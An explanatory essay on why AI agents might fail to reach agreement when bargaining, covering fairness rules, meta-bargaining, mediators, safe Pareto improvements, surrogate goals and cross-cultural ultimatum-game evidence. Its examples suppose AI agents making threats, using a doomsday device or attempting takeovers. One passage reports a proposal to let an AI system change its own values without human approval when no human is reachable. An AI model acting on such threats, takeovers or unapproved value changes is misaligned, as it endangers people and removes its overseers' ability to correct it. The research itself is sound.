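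The argument that capable agents will converge because they find the most effective methods works for chess openings or engine designs. In bargaining, however, how effective a method is depends on who is on the other side. Suppose one agent has learned to bargain where nine in ten agents accept a demand for $6, and another has learned among agents who follow Yudkowsky's policy. The first does best by demanding $6, and the second does best by asking for $5. Both have learned correctly from their surroundings, and more practice in the same surroundings would only make them surer, but when they meet, they disagree about what to expect.

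Agents could notice this if they had enough time to study each other. DiGiovanni replies that agents may face high-stakes negotiations well before they are extremely capable. They need enough power to be a party to the negotiation, which is different from being good at bargaining, and competition may push them to commit early.

He is still fairly optimistic. He expects extreme demands to be unusual because fewer agents will accept them than fair ones, which makes them riskier. He also notes that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical ideas of fairness. If one agent in twenty insisted on $6 no matter what, and the rest followed Yudkowsky's policy, the average loss per encounter would be less than 2% of the value. Agents that make thousands of small deals could tolerate that loss, but the low average would be less reassuring if two or three agents bargained once over something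 irreplaceable. DiGiovanni adds that AI systems may have values very unlike ours, and some might have little to lose from a conflict.

### Whether the problem grows with the agents

Much of the optimism rests on the idea that superintelligent agents can solve problems that look impossible to us. Soto accepts this for problems of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at the board game Go, where the human doesn't get better as the AI system improves. Beating a copy of yourself at Go is different, because the copy improves whenever you do. Soto thinks that reliably reaching efficient outcomes is more like playing the copy. As all the agents become more intelligent, they find better ways to coordinate, but each also finds cleverer ways to get a slightly larger share.

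He concedes that the means of coordinating might grow much faster than the means of gaming them, in which case agents of similar intelligence would coordinate easily once they were intelligent enough. But he argues that this is an extra assumption, which doesn't follow from high intelligence alone. A participant in Wei Dai's discussion raised the same doubt about lying, saying it isn't clear that the ability to see through deception improves faster than the ability to deceive.

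The comparison with Go is imperfect because one player in Go has to lose, while two bargainers can both do well. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, a contest over patience affects only how much each side gets. Such contests become destructive when agents commit without knowing each other's demands, as in the game with demands of 60 and 40. The argument is therefore strongest if capable agents get better at making early commitments before they get better at coordinating them. Soto thinks deliberation by such agents will very probably be mostly safe because of the habits and values they are likely to have.

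### Bargaining over the rule

Agents who know that they follow different rules could try to agree on one before they divide anything. Torges argues that they would face the same problem in choosing a rule, and that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". Alice gets more of the data centre under Nash's rule than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so she will argue for Nash's rule and Bob will argue against it. They then need some way of choosing between rules, and each way of choosing will favour one of them.

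He considers the reply that reasonable agents would talk it through, and might look for axioms both could accept and adopt whatever rule follows from them. He thinks this is possible but sees no guarantee that training will produce agents that reason this way. Training or an early commitment may also have fixed an agent's preferred rule before the discussion starts.

Game theorists have studied a more formal way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach agreement. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the economist Eric van Damme with first modelling such agents. His paper, *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), describes a game in which each player names a bargaining rule and claims whatever that rule gives them. If the claims are incompatible, the players rule out every outcome that gives either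 of them more than they just claimed. They then apply the same two rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat this until the claims are compatible.

In the data centre, suppose Alice names Nash's rule and Bob names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Alice first claims 66.7% and Bob claims 38.2%. The outcomes they rule out don't include Nash's solution, so by contraction independence Alice's claim doesn't change. Bob's claim shrinks because ruling out outcomes reduces his best possible gain more than hers. It falls to 35.6%, then to 34.4% and 33.9%, and approaches the 33.3% that Nash's rule gives him.

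If both had named the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Alice would have got 61.8%, so she gains by switching to Nash's. If both name Nash's rule, neither can gain by switching to another permitted rule. Van Damme proved that Nash's is the only permitted rule that is an equilibrium in this sense for every bargaining problem. This shows that Torges's regress can stop, because Alice and Bob can have a reason to settle on the same rule even if they start with different ones and disagree about which is fair.

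The result rests on strong assumptions, though. Van Damme permits only rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity (roughly, a player benefits when the opponent becomes more afraid of risk). Scale invariance excludes the egalitarian and utilitarian rules. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removed these restrictions by designing a different game that permits every rule and any number of players and also supports Nash's solution.

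The players must also agree to play that particular game, and this assumption is harder to remove because different games favour different rules. Van Damme's game involves shrinking the set of outcomes and repeating the procedure, which suits a rule with contraction independence. Youngsub Chun modified the game in 1988 so that it singles out the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, according to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai--Smorodinsky solution* (2003). *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modified Chun's game in turn and got the egalitarian rule. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992), the players instead repeatedly improve the disagreement point until they approach an efficient outcome.

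Alice would therefore want to play van Damme's game, and Bob would want to play Chun's. They would now disagree about which game to play instead of which rule to use, much as Torges predicted. His regress doesn't quite prove that they must fail to agree, since they might find one game more natural or already have it in common, but their intelligence doesn't give them that common starting point.

A society of agents might drift towards whichever bargaining norm is easiest to maintain. Tatur, in *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems*, studies economies in which agents can override the accepted norm at a cost. The norm that is easiest to maintain can be Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about technology. Agents that develop in different technological conditions could therefore settle on different norms.

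### Fixing the rule in advance

If capable agents may not find a common rule by themselves, people could try to give them one. Torges thinks that developers are in a better position to agree than their systems will be later, partly because they know less. Suppose two developers expect their systems to divide a data centre one day, but neither knows whether its system will be in Alice's position or in Bob's. If the two positions are equally likely, each developer expects 50% of the capacity under Nash's rule and 50% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. They have no reason to fight over which rule to adopt, and a good reason to adopt the same one. Once Alice's developer knows which position its system is in, it stands to gain 4.9% of the capacity by insisting on Nash's rule. (Torges cites a similar point by the political scientist Oran Young about negotiators who don't know which deals are possible.)

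Developers can't directly install a bargaining rule in today's systems, because the rules a trained model follows are only implicit in it. Torges suggests that developers could instead agree on features of training, such as the rewards, the environments in which the systems practise, or the instructions for people who rate the systems' behaviour. They could also run tournaments between their systems before release. More ambitiously, they could build one joint system, which would have no counterpart to bargain with. Torges prefers this in principle but expects it to be harder to arrange. He knows of no case in which organisations merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem; they usually agree on technical standards instead.

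An agreement on compatible training would be easy to maintain, since a developer that broke it would expose its own system to conflict, but reaching one is harder. Torges models the developers' choice as another game of Bach or Stravinsky, because each set of features favours one developer over the other. If one developer is clearly ahead, it can choose first and the other will follow. In a close race, they may lock in different choices at the same time. If they release one system after another, each may accept some early failures in the hope that the other will switch. A rule that new systems must pass tests against existing ones would make later developers adapt, but it would also reward whoever released first.

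A mediator could do part of this work. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), propose mediating between the people who choose the agents, before the agents meet. In one example, two firms must each pick a format for their negotiating agents' messages. If both pick free-form language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both pick a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats differ, each loses 2. When each firm picks at random with the probabilities game theory predicts, their combined payoff averages about 1.8, compared with 8 if their formats match.

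A mediator with money can solve this by promising each firm a bonus of 8 if that firm alone picks free-form language. Free-form language is then each firm's better choice whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator never has to pay. The mediator could also toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both firms, which gives each 4 on average. Neither firm would gain by ignoring the recommendation if it expects the other to follow it.

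These devices are effective, but the mediator has to decide how to use them. If the bonuses were reversed, the structured format would win and the second firm would get the 5. Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider a mediator for two people who each choose one of 13 language models to bargain for them. They calculate from the models' recorded results that recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to people who follow the recommendation, would raise the combined payoff by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original total. They did not test the vouchers. The scheme maximises the sum of the two payoffs, but Madmon and Tennenholtz note that it could instead maximise their product or reduce the gap between them, so the mediator has to choose among the same principles that divide the agents.

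They acknowledge that someone who does well without a mediator may lose from having one, and suggest that mediators could be required to leave everyone at least as well off. Both sides would then accept a mediator more readily, but many outcomes would meet this requirement and the two sides would rank them differently. A reader of an essay by the research organisation Forethought argued that trust in a neutral intermediary would allow whole classes of deals that people never attempt now. A company that hosts both agents on its platform can impose a mediator of its choice. Two governments have no such host, so they would have to agree on who builds the mediator and what it should maximise. Agreeing would be easier before either government could tell which choice favoured it.

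## Agreements that make failed bargaining less costly

Two governments that can't agree on a mediator, or on a rule for dividing what they dispute, may still agree to limit the damage if negotiations fail. Suppose two agents each gain 50 from an agreement and lose 100 if bargaining fails, which happens 10% of the time. Each can expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. If they agree beforehand to reduce each agent's loss from failure to 10, each can expect 44, without having to discuss who should get what.

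The agents are sure to gain only if they go on bargaining as before, because a milder failure makes it less risky to hold out for more. If both raise their demands and the failure rate climbs to 25%, each expects 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 10 = 35, so the gain disappears. At any higher rate, they are worse off than before the agreement. Other people affected by a failure might still prefer the new arrangement, since the expected damage to each agent falls from 10 to 2.5, but the agents would have no reason of their own to agree to it.

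A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Most work on SPIs concerns how to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing what the agents demand.

### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that discover oil in the desert between them. Each can send its army to claim the desert, and if both do, they fight a war. Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts. Here is a simplified version with illustrative payoffs.

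| With armies | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also press their claims without armies. Suppose that if both make demands unarmed, they reach a stalemate that lowers each country's payoff by 1, and the payoffs of the other three outcomes stay the same. Neither country would disarm alone, because the other could then invade, so they would need a binding agreement to disarm together.

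Disarming alone makes demanding more attractive. With armies, Aliceland's representative does better by demanding only if the chance that Bobbesia demands is below one sixth, but without armies that threshold rises to one half. So the two countries also instruct their representatives to treat an unarmed stalemate as if each side lost 5. The representatives then face the old game with new labels and should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now reach a stalemate, and each country loses 1 instead of 5. Otherwise the payoffs are the same as before. The improvement is "safe" because neither government has to estimate how likely war was.

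Proofs of this kind assume that representatives never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Human representatives might not meet the second condition, because they would know that a stalemate isn't really as bad as a war. An AI agent could meet it if its developers gave it preferences under which a stalemate really was as bad as a war.

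### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent originally cares about. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose Bob demands 10 from Alice and threatens to destroy her servers if she refuses. Destroying them would cost her 30 and him 5, and she gives in to such demands 60% of the time. Without a surrogate goal, Bob expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and Alice expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18.

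1. Alice builds a successor that shares her goals but also hates the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size, slightly more than it hates losing the servers.
2. She lets Bob verify this and leaves the bargaining to her successor.
3. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere, which would cost him 4. The successor gives in to this threat as often as Alice would have given in to the old one, so Bob expects 4.4 and prefers the new threat.
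4. If the successor refuses, Bob makes the sphere and leaves the servers alone. By Alice's original goals, her expected loss falls from 18 to 6.

Alice doesn't need Bob's agreement for any of this, whereas Aliceland could only disarm together with Bobbesia. She may not need to change her successor's goals in general either. According to the research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, the successor only needs to respond to threats about the sphere as it would to equally credible threats about the servers. If Bob isn't sure it will do this, Alice can compensate for the risk by making it easier for him to use the sphere as a threat.

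But Alice herself loses nothing when Bob makes the sphere, so she is tempted to refuse more often. If Bob expects that, he will go back to threatening the servers. A successor that really hates the sphere has no such temptation, so an agent may have to adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, and then let the successor decide what to concede.

### Renegotiation programs

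Agents that can read each other's code can limit the damage without changing their goals. Each submits a program that makes its original demands but also names a milder outcome to replace a clash:

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    play my original strategy
else:
    result = what our two original strategies would produce
    if result is wasteful and our proposed replacements match:
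        play my part of the replacement
    else:
        play my part of result
```

In the earlier example of two agents choosing a successor's values, one program demanded 50% and the other demanded 80%, backed by a doomsday device. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda adds a renegotiation step to both programs. They make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without using the device. The agents still fight, but they avoid the worst outcome. They could also propose to simulate the war and abide by the result.

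*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves that an agent expects to do at least as well by adding a renegotiation step to any program it is considering, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. If the agents' proposals in that step match, the agent gets something at least as good as it would have got without the step, and otherwise it gets the same outcome as before.

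But the proposals have to match, and the agents may disagree about them too. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners.

| Scheduling Game | Bob: slot 1 | Bob: slot 2 | Bob: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, nobody meets, even though slot 3 would be better for both owners than not meeting. But if Alice's program proposes slot 1 as the replacement and Bob's proposes slot 3, they still don't meet.

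### What the agents can guarantee themselves

DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this problem by having each program specify a set of replacement outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other agent's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule in both programs picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both agents. For example, Alice might accept slots 1 and 3, and Bob slots 2 and 3. They would then meet at slot 3, although each had also accepted a slot they preferred.

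Slot 3 gives Alice 1, the same as she would have got by conceding slot 2 to Bob. The paper's main theorem generalises this. Under its assumptions, agents always expect to do at least as well with programs that guarantee each of them the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. No agent then does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other.

Alice can add slot 3 to her set without weakening her position. It gives Bob only 1, the same as he gets by conceding slot 1, so he gains nothing by holding out for it. If she accepted a fallback worth 2 to him, he would have a reason to reject slot 1 and wait for the fallback.

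The guarantee's value depends on how bad it is to concede. Suppose two countries can split a territory worth 100 however they like, and a war would leave each with −50. A country that concedes everything gets zero, so the guarantee raises the worst case from −50 to zero, but the whole 100 could still go to waste. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this guaranteed minimum can't be raised in general, because agents with some possible beliefs won't do better.

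The theorem doesn't require the agents to share an idea of fairness, or even to predict each other correctly. It does require a good deal else:

- Both agents know all the payoffs and can read each other's programs.
- They choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.
- When two programs look equally good to an agent, it chooses the one that accepts more replacements.
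- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both agents as the current choice, the new choice is at least as good for both too.
- Each agent is certain that the other won't bargain harder against it because it offers a fallback.

The last of these is the most doubtful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda says that the paper's algorithm should be reworked because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which would leave Bob little to lose by bargaining harder against Alice. She could instead offer him slot 3 only if he doesn't bargain harder because of the offer. According to the agenda, this repair should be straightforward, but its formal details still need checking. The agenda also raises the possibility that agents will set their demands by a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, and be tougher on those that do.

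### Why a fallback can raise demands

In Alice and Bob's 60/40 game, a clash left both with nothing, so demanding 60 was worthwhile only if the other player had less than a one-third chance of demanding it too. Now suppose they know that a clash will leave them with 40 each, as the theorem guarantees. Demanding 60 can then do no worse than demanding 40, so both demand 60. Together they gain 80 if they would otherwise have clashed, but lose 20 if one of them would otherwise have yielded.

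The theorem holds in both cases because it takes each agent's beliefs about the other's program as given. It doesn't show whether the agents do better or worse than they would have if neither had known about fallbacks when writing its program.

An agent may therefore refuse to take part unless it knows that taking part won't raise the other side's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two ways to make this precise. Under "participation independence", Alice's demand is the same as it would have been if Bob had refused the SPI. Under "foreknowledge independence", it is the same as if she had known from the start that he would refuse. Suppose Alice expects Bob to take part and writes a program that demands 60 whether or not he does. If she had known he would refuse, she would have demanded only 50. Her program satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge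 independence. It is unsettled which condition agents would insist on.

Both conditions are hard to verify because an agent's code may not show what the agent would otherwise have demanded. Bob's promise in Yudkowsky's stepping-down procedure is hard to verify for the same reason. Surrogate goals might make verification easier. If Alice gives her successor a surrogate goal and lets the successor make every bargaining decision, Bob may only need to check that the change of goals is real. The agenda treats this as an open question.

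### Promises that others can check by watching

Agents can also rely on promises that don't require anyone to read code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check by observing what happens in the game. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use "token games" in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Each player writes a move on a piece of paper, and the players reveal their papers at the same time. The papers have no effect by themselves, but the players have already committed to act in the real game according to what the papers show.

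In one example, Alice and Bob play a game of Chicken in which Bob has a third option, to concede, which gives Alice 8 and him nothing. He would never choose it on his own, because swerving always gives him more. But the total payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, and with binding payments both players can benefit from it.

| Moves on the papers | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
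|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Alice writes "dare" and Bob writes "swerve", for example, Bob concedes in the real game and Alice pays him 3 of her 8. Every payoff in the token game is half the old payoff plus 2.5, so daring is worthwhile under the same condition as before, when the other player's chance of daring is below one sixth. If the players had raised only the crash payoff, from −9 to −2, the threshold would have risen to two fifths.

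The new payoffs remove the incentive to raise demands, but only because a clash is still bad for the players. When both papers say "dare", the players hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash.

An outsider can make the crash unnecessary. In ordinary Chicken, where Bob can't concede, the players could sell an outsider the right to collect 24 from them if both write "dare". If both did, they would choose a safe outcome in the real game and pay the 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. An outsider who expects each player to write "dare" one time in six would pay up to 2/3 for this right, and the players keep that payment whatever happens. If the outsider is right about the odds and pays the full 2/3, the players' combined expected payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. The scheme assumes that players can transfer value to outsiders freely and without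 limit. Companies in a commercial dispute might come close to this, but two governments on the brink of war could hardly find a buyer able to receive as much value as the war would destroy.

### Why agents might not use an SPI

An SPI compares each original strategy only with an altered version of itself, so it doesn't establish that the altered version is better than every other strategy. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. Suppose Aliceland thinks there is a 20% chance that Bobbesia will demand the desert. With armies, Aliceland's representative would refrain, because refraining is worth 0.8 on average and demanding is worth 0.6. Under the SPI the representative still refrains, since it treats a stalemate as if it were a war. But the government knows that a stalemate would lose it only 1, so it would expect 1.4 from ordering its representative to demand.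 If both governments do this, they will have disarmed but made a clash certain.

One response is to look for changes that improve on any set of strategies the agents might use, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. Another is to have an agent adopt a surrogate goal before it considers its other commitments, so that whoever makes the demands already has a real stake in what happens if those demands fail.

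Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible protection against AI systems with harmful goals, but if a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach a human. Hasty commitments, which a commitment race encourages, could also rule out SPIs.

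In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) will "likely be used by default", because advanced agents would see that everyone gains from them, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It also reports that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, though they help with some tasks. This is an informal impression from early 2026, without published test results, and it is more about the models' skill as research assistants than their behaviour in negotiations. The Center plans to test whether models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs. In a separate announcement, it says the whole field has about two and a half full-time researchers.

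### Choosing among SPIs

Agents who want a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) may have several to choose from and rank them differently. Two countries might agree to replace a war with a lottery, for example, but disagree about the odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld estimated how often it arises by generating 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs.

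| Type of SPI | Games with an SPI | Games where both can gain but prefer different SPIs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions, as in the Demand Game | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 8.4% |

Payments make SPIs far more common, but they also give the players more to disagree about. Where changed instructions allow an SPI, the players prefer different ones about 3% of the time. With token games and payments, they prefer different ones 18% of the time. In another 33% of all games, payments allow only SPIs that benefit one player, so the other has no reason of their own to sign. Random payoffs don't resemble those of any particular negotiation, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often real agents would disagree.

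The 2024 theorem solves the selection problem only to the extent that each agent gets what it would have got by conceding. In the Scheduling Game, the owners meet at slot 3 and get a total of 2, while slot 1 or slot 2 would have given them a total of 4. They avoid the worst result but don't settle which of the better slots to use.

SPIs of this kind therefore limit the damage from disagreement but don't resolve it. Suppose agreement is worth 50 to each agent, failure does each of them 100 in damage, and bargaining fails 10% of the time. Compared with certain agreement, each agent loses 15 on average, 10 from the damage and 5 from the missed deal. An SPI that reduces the damage from 100 to 10 lowers this average loss to 6, of which 5 still comes from the missed deal. An SPI could prevent most of the loss when failure means a devastating war, because nearly all of that loss is damage. It would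 help little when failure only means that a sale falls through, because there is little damage to prevent and the agents still need to agree on a price.

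## Evidence from human bargaining

How often bargainers fail to agree depends on what each expects the other to accept, and those expectations can't be derived from theory. People learn them from the communities they grow up in. Researchers have measured their effects mostly with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing.

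### What people offer and refuse

A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, report that university students behave very differently. Their average offer is usually between 40% and 45%, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. (Torges gives the range for Western students' average offers as 42% to 48%.)

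Twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers to find out how far this pattern extends. Each pair played once, anonymously, for a stake of at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 25% of the stake among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. Refusal rates varied just as much.

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
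|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

Whether a low offer leads to failure depends on who receives it. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15%, and responders nearly always accepted what they were offered. When the same experimenter ran the same procedure with students in Los Angeles, the average offer was 48%. Nobody paired a Machiguenga proposer with a student, but students' usual refusals suggest that they would reject a 15% offer at least half the time. A bargaining habit that causes almost no conflict within one group could therefore cause many failures when its members bargain with outsiders.

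Generous offers can also be refused. The Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Henrich and colleagues connect this to a local custom under which accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. Sharing a culture doesn't guarantee agreement either. The Hadza refused almost a quarter of each other's offers. They share food largely because they fear gossip and ostracism, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into camp.

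In one Ecuadorian community, two groups with different bargaining norms, the Achuar and the Quichua, often intermarry. The experimenter paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of refusal. Achuar proposers still offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%, despite the groups' long contact. Proposers lost little by keeping to different norms, because responders refused only two of the 29 offers. The sample is small, with about 15 proposers in each group.

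Two features of a society together account for 47% of the variation in average offers: how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating outside the family, and how large, complex and market-based the society is. Age, sex, wealth and schooling mostly didn't predict what individuals did. Torges compares a person's upbringing to an AI system's training and infers that separately trained systems may also learn different rules. The comparison is reasonable for what is learned from one's surroundings, but the differences between AI systems could be larger than those between people, because AI systems lack our shared evolutionary history, or smaller, because two systems may share most of their training data. AI systems might not feel insulted by a low offer, but Torges suggests that they could learn to refuse low offers by imitating people or through training that resembles evolution.

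Human proposers also have to guess what the other side will accept. Henrich and colleagues used the refusals in each group to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. In six groups, the average offer was higher than the most pessimistic of 1,000 simulated estimates, as if proposers were leaving a safety margin. An AI proposer that could read the responder's code wouldn't need a margin. Responders would reject fewer offers but get less, which would give them a reason to commit to a higher minimum beforehand.

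### How often bargaining fails

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Neither player got anything in about one bargain in six, even though the players in each experiment usually came from the same place and often from the same university.

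Offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but responders in Asia refused offers of the same size more often than those in the United States, and Americans in the east refused them more often than those in the west. Oosterbeek and colleagues are careful about calling such differences cultural, since most studies test only one city per country. They tried to explain the results with national scores for individualism, trust and other traits, but found only that proposers offered less in countries with more respect for authority.

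Responders in some of the experiments had to state the lowest offer they would accept before they saw the actual one. Their refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher than that of responders who saw the offer first. This may be relevant to AI agents that fix their minimum demands in advance, but the difference comes from comparing separate studies. The proposers also couldn't see the minimum before making their offers, so the responders decided early without the strategic advantage that makes early commitment attractive in Schelling's examples.

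Higher stakes reduced refusals slightly. A 48% increase in the money at stake had the same effect as offering the responder one more percentage point of it. If AI agents behaved similarly, raising the stakes alone would do little to prevent a clash.

There is less evidence about people from different cultures playing each other. Torges quotes a 2011 summary by Matsumoto and Hwang, which says that a few studies found no difference but most found less cooperation and more competition between cultures than within one. He considers this weak support for his argument, because people may distrust strangers, which would produce the same result even if both sides had identical ideas about a fair split.

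### Obvious meeting points

Bargainers who can't talk may still agree if one option stands out and each expects the other to pick it. Such an option is called a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested how well this works when the players' interests differ slightly. In one game, about Chicago skyscrapers, people imagined they were playing with a University of Chicago student. If their choices matched, both players would earn the same amount in one version and different amounts in another.

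When payoffs were equal, players often coordinated on the option with the more prominent label. When each player stood to gain very slightly more from a different option, the labels became much less effective and players often failed to match. The total to be gained had hardly changed, so the difficulty came from the players having different favourites.

Crawford and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how many steps ahead each player thinks. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between Bach and Stravinsky again. A player who doesn't think about the other goes to their own favourite. One who thinks a step ahead expects this and gives in. If both think one step ahead, both give in, so Alice goes to Stravinsky and Bob to Bach. If both think two steps ahead, each expects the other to give in, so both insist and they miss each other again. They meet if one thinks exactly one step further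 than the other, but not if both think equally far ahead. In this model, deeper reasoning doesn't help unless each player also learns how deeply the other is reasoning.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made players more likely to coordinate on the prominent label when their payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. In the unequal games, players matched about as often as they would in the equilibrium where both randomise. For example, if each player gets 11 for matching on their favourite option and 10 for matching on the other, they match 49.9% of the time in that equilibrium, about as often as if each tossed a coin.

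AI agents that can talk, or toss a coin that both can see, can coordinate better that way than by relying on labels. The experiments are more relevant to agents that commit at the same time, or that deliberately avoid learning what the other has done. Even then, an equal split might be a stronger focal point than the name of a skyscraper, because it also seems fair.

### Which compromises people endorse

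Disagreement over bargaining rules would matter less if nearly everyone preferred the same rule. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health policies affecting three equally large groups. A policy might lower the cost of a medical visit or shorten the wait for an appointment. Here is an illustrative case with numbers in the same range as the study's.

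| Policy | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $101 | $101 | $1 | 203 | 10,201 |
| B | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |
| C | $51 | $51 | $1 | 103 | 2,601 |

The utilitarian rule picks policy A because it has the largest sum, and Nash's rule picks B because it has the largest product. Moore and colleagues focused on cases where these rules disagree. Each of their four conditions had 102 participants, and three of the conditions added charts to help people compare the numbers.

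Between 67% and 76% of answers agreed with Nash's rule when people saw charts, compared with 54% when they didn't. At most 18% of answers agreed with the utilitarian choice, even with a chart that showed the sum as an area and so should have favoured it. When Nash's choice differed from the one that maximises the smallest gain, or from those of utilitarian rules that penalise inequality, people also preferred Nash's.

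This makes Nash's rule a promising candidate for developers who want their systems to share a bargaining rule, but participants did not all agree on it. Two participants chosen at random would have picked the same policy about 61% of the time in the most favourable condition and 40% without charts. The comparison also leaves out the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. And because all the groups' gains were in the same unit, it doesn't test one of the main attractions of Nash's rule, that it works without a common unit.

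The participants were also judging a compromise between other people. Someone in group 1, who would lose $50 by accepting policy B instead of A, might find the utilitarian argument more convincing. The two rules disagreed in only 0.8% of the possible cases built from the values 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17% of cases with random values between 1 and 101.

Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the two rules led to different policies, GPT-4, a model from 2023, favoured Nash's rule even more strongly than people did. When both rules led to the same policy, it often did no better than chance on the cases built from three values, but it did better on those with random values. Smaller models were closer to chance overall. GPT-4's apparent support for Nash's rule therefore doesn't establish that it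 was following the rule, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

### When more foresight makes agreement harder

Negotiators who know more can find better deals, but they can also see more clearly what they stand to gain by holding out. Oran Young, whom Torges cites on agreements between developers, made this argument in 1989. If negotiators know the full range of efficient deals, each will use commitments and other tactics to try to get the one that suits it best. If they don't know the range, they have to explore it together. They may miss some gains, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate over who gets what.

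Suppose the best deals between two governments are worth 100 in total. Governments that don't know this settle for a deal worth 80, while those that do get 100 unless they reach a stalemate, which leaves them with nothing. Knowing more is better on average only if a stalemate happens less than 20% of the time. If a stalemate led to a war that left them with a total loss of 100, the limit would fall to 10%.

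Young's claim rests on reasoning about incentives, not measurement, but it doesn't depend on the negotiators being human. AI agents that could quickly work out every possible deal would lose the protection that ignorance gives. Torges adds that people tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains, and that the value they place on a gain grows less than proportionately with its size. Both tendencies make them keener to avoid disaster than to win a larger share. He thinks AI systems are less likely to have these tendencies, though some might.

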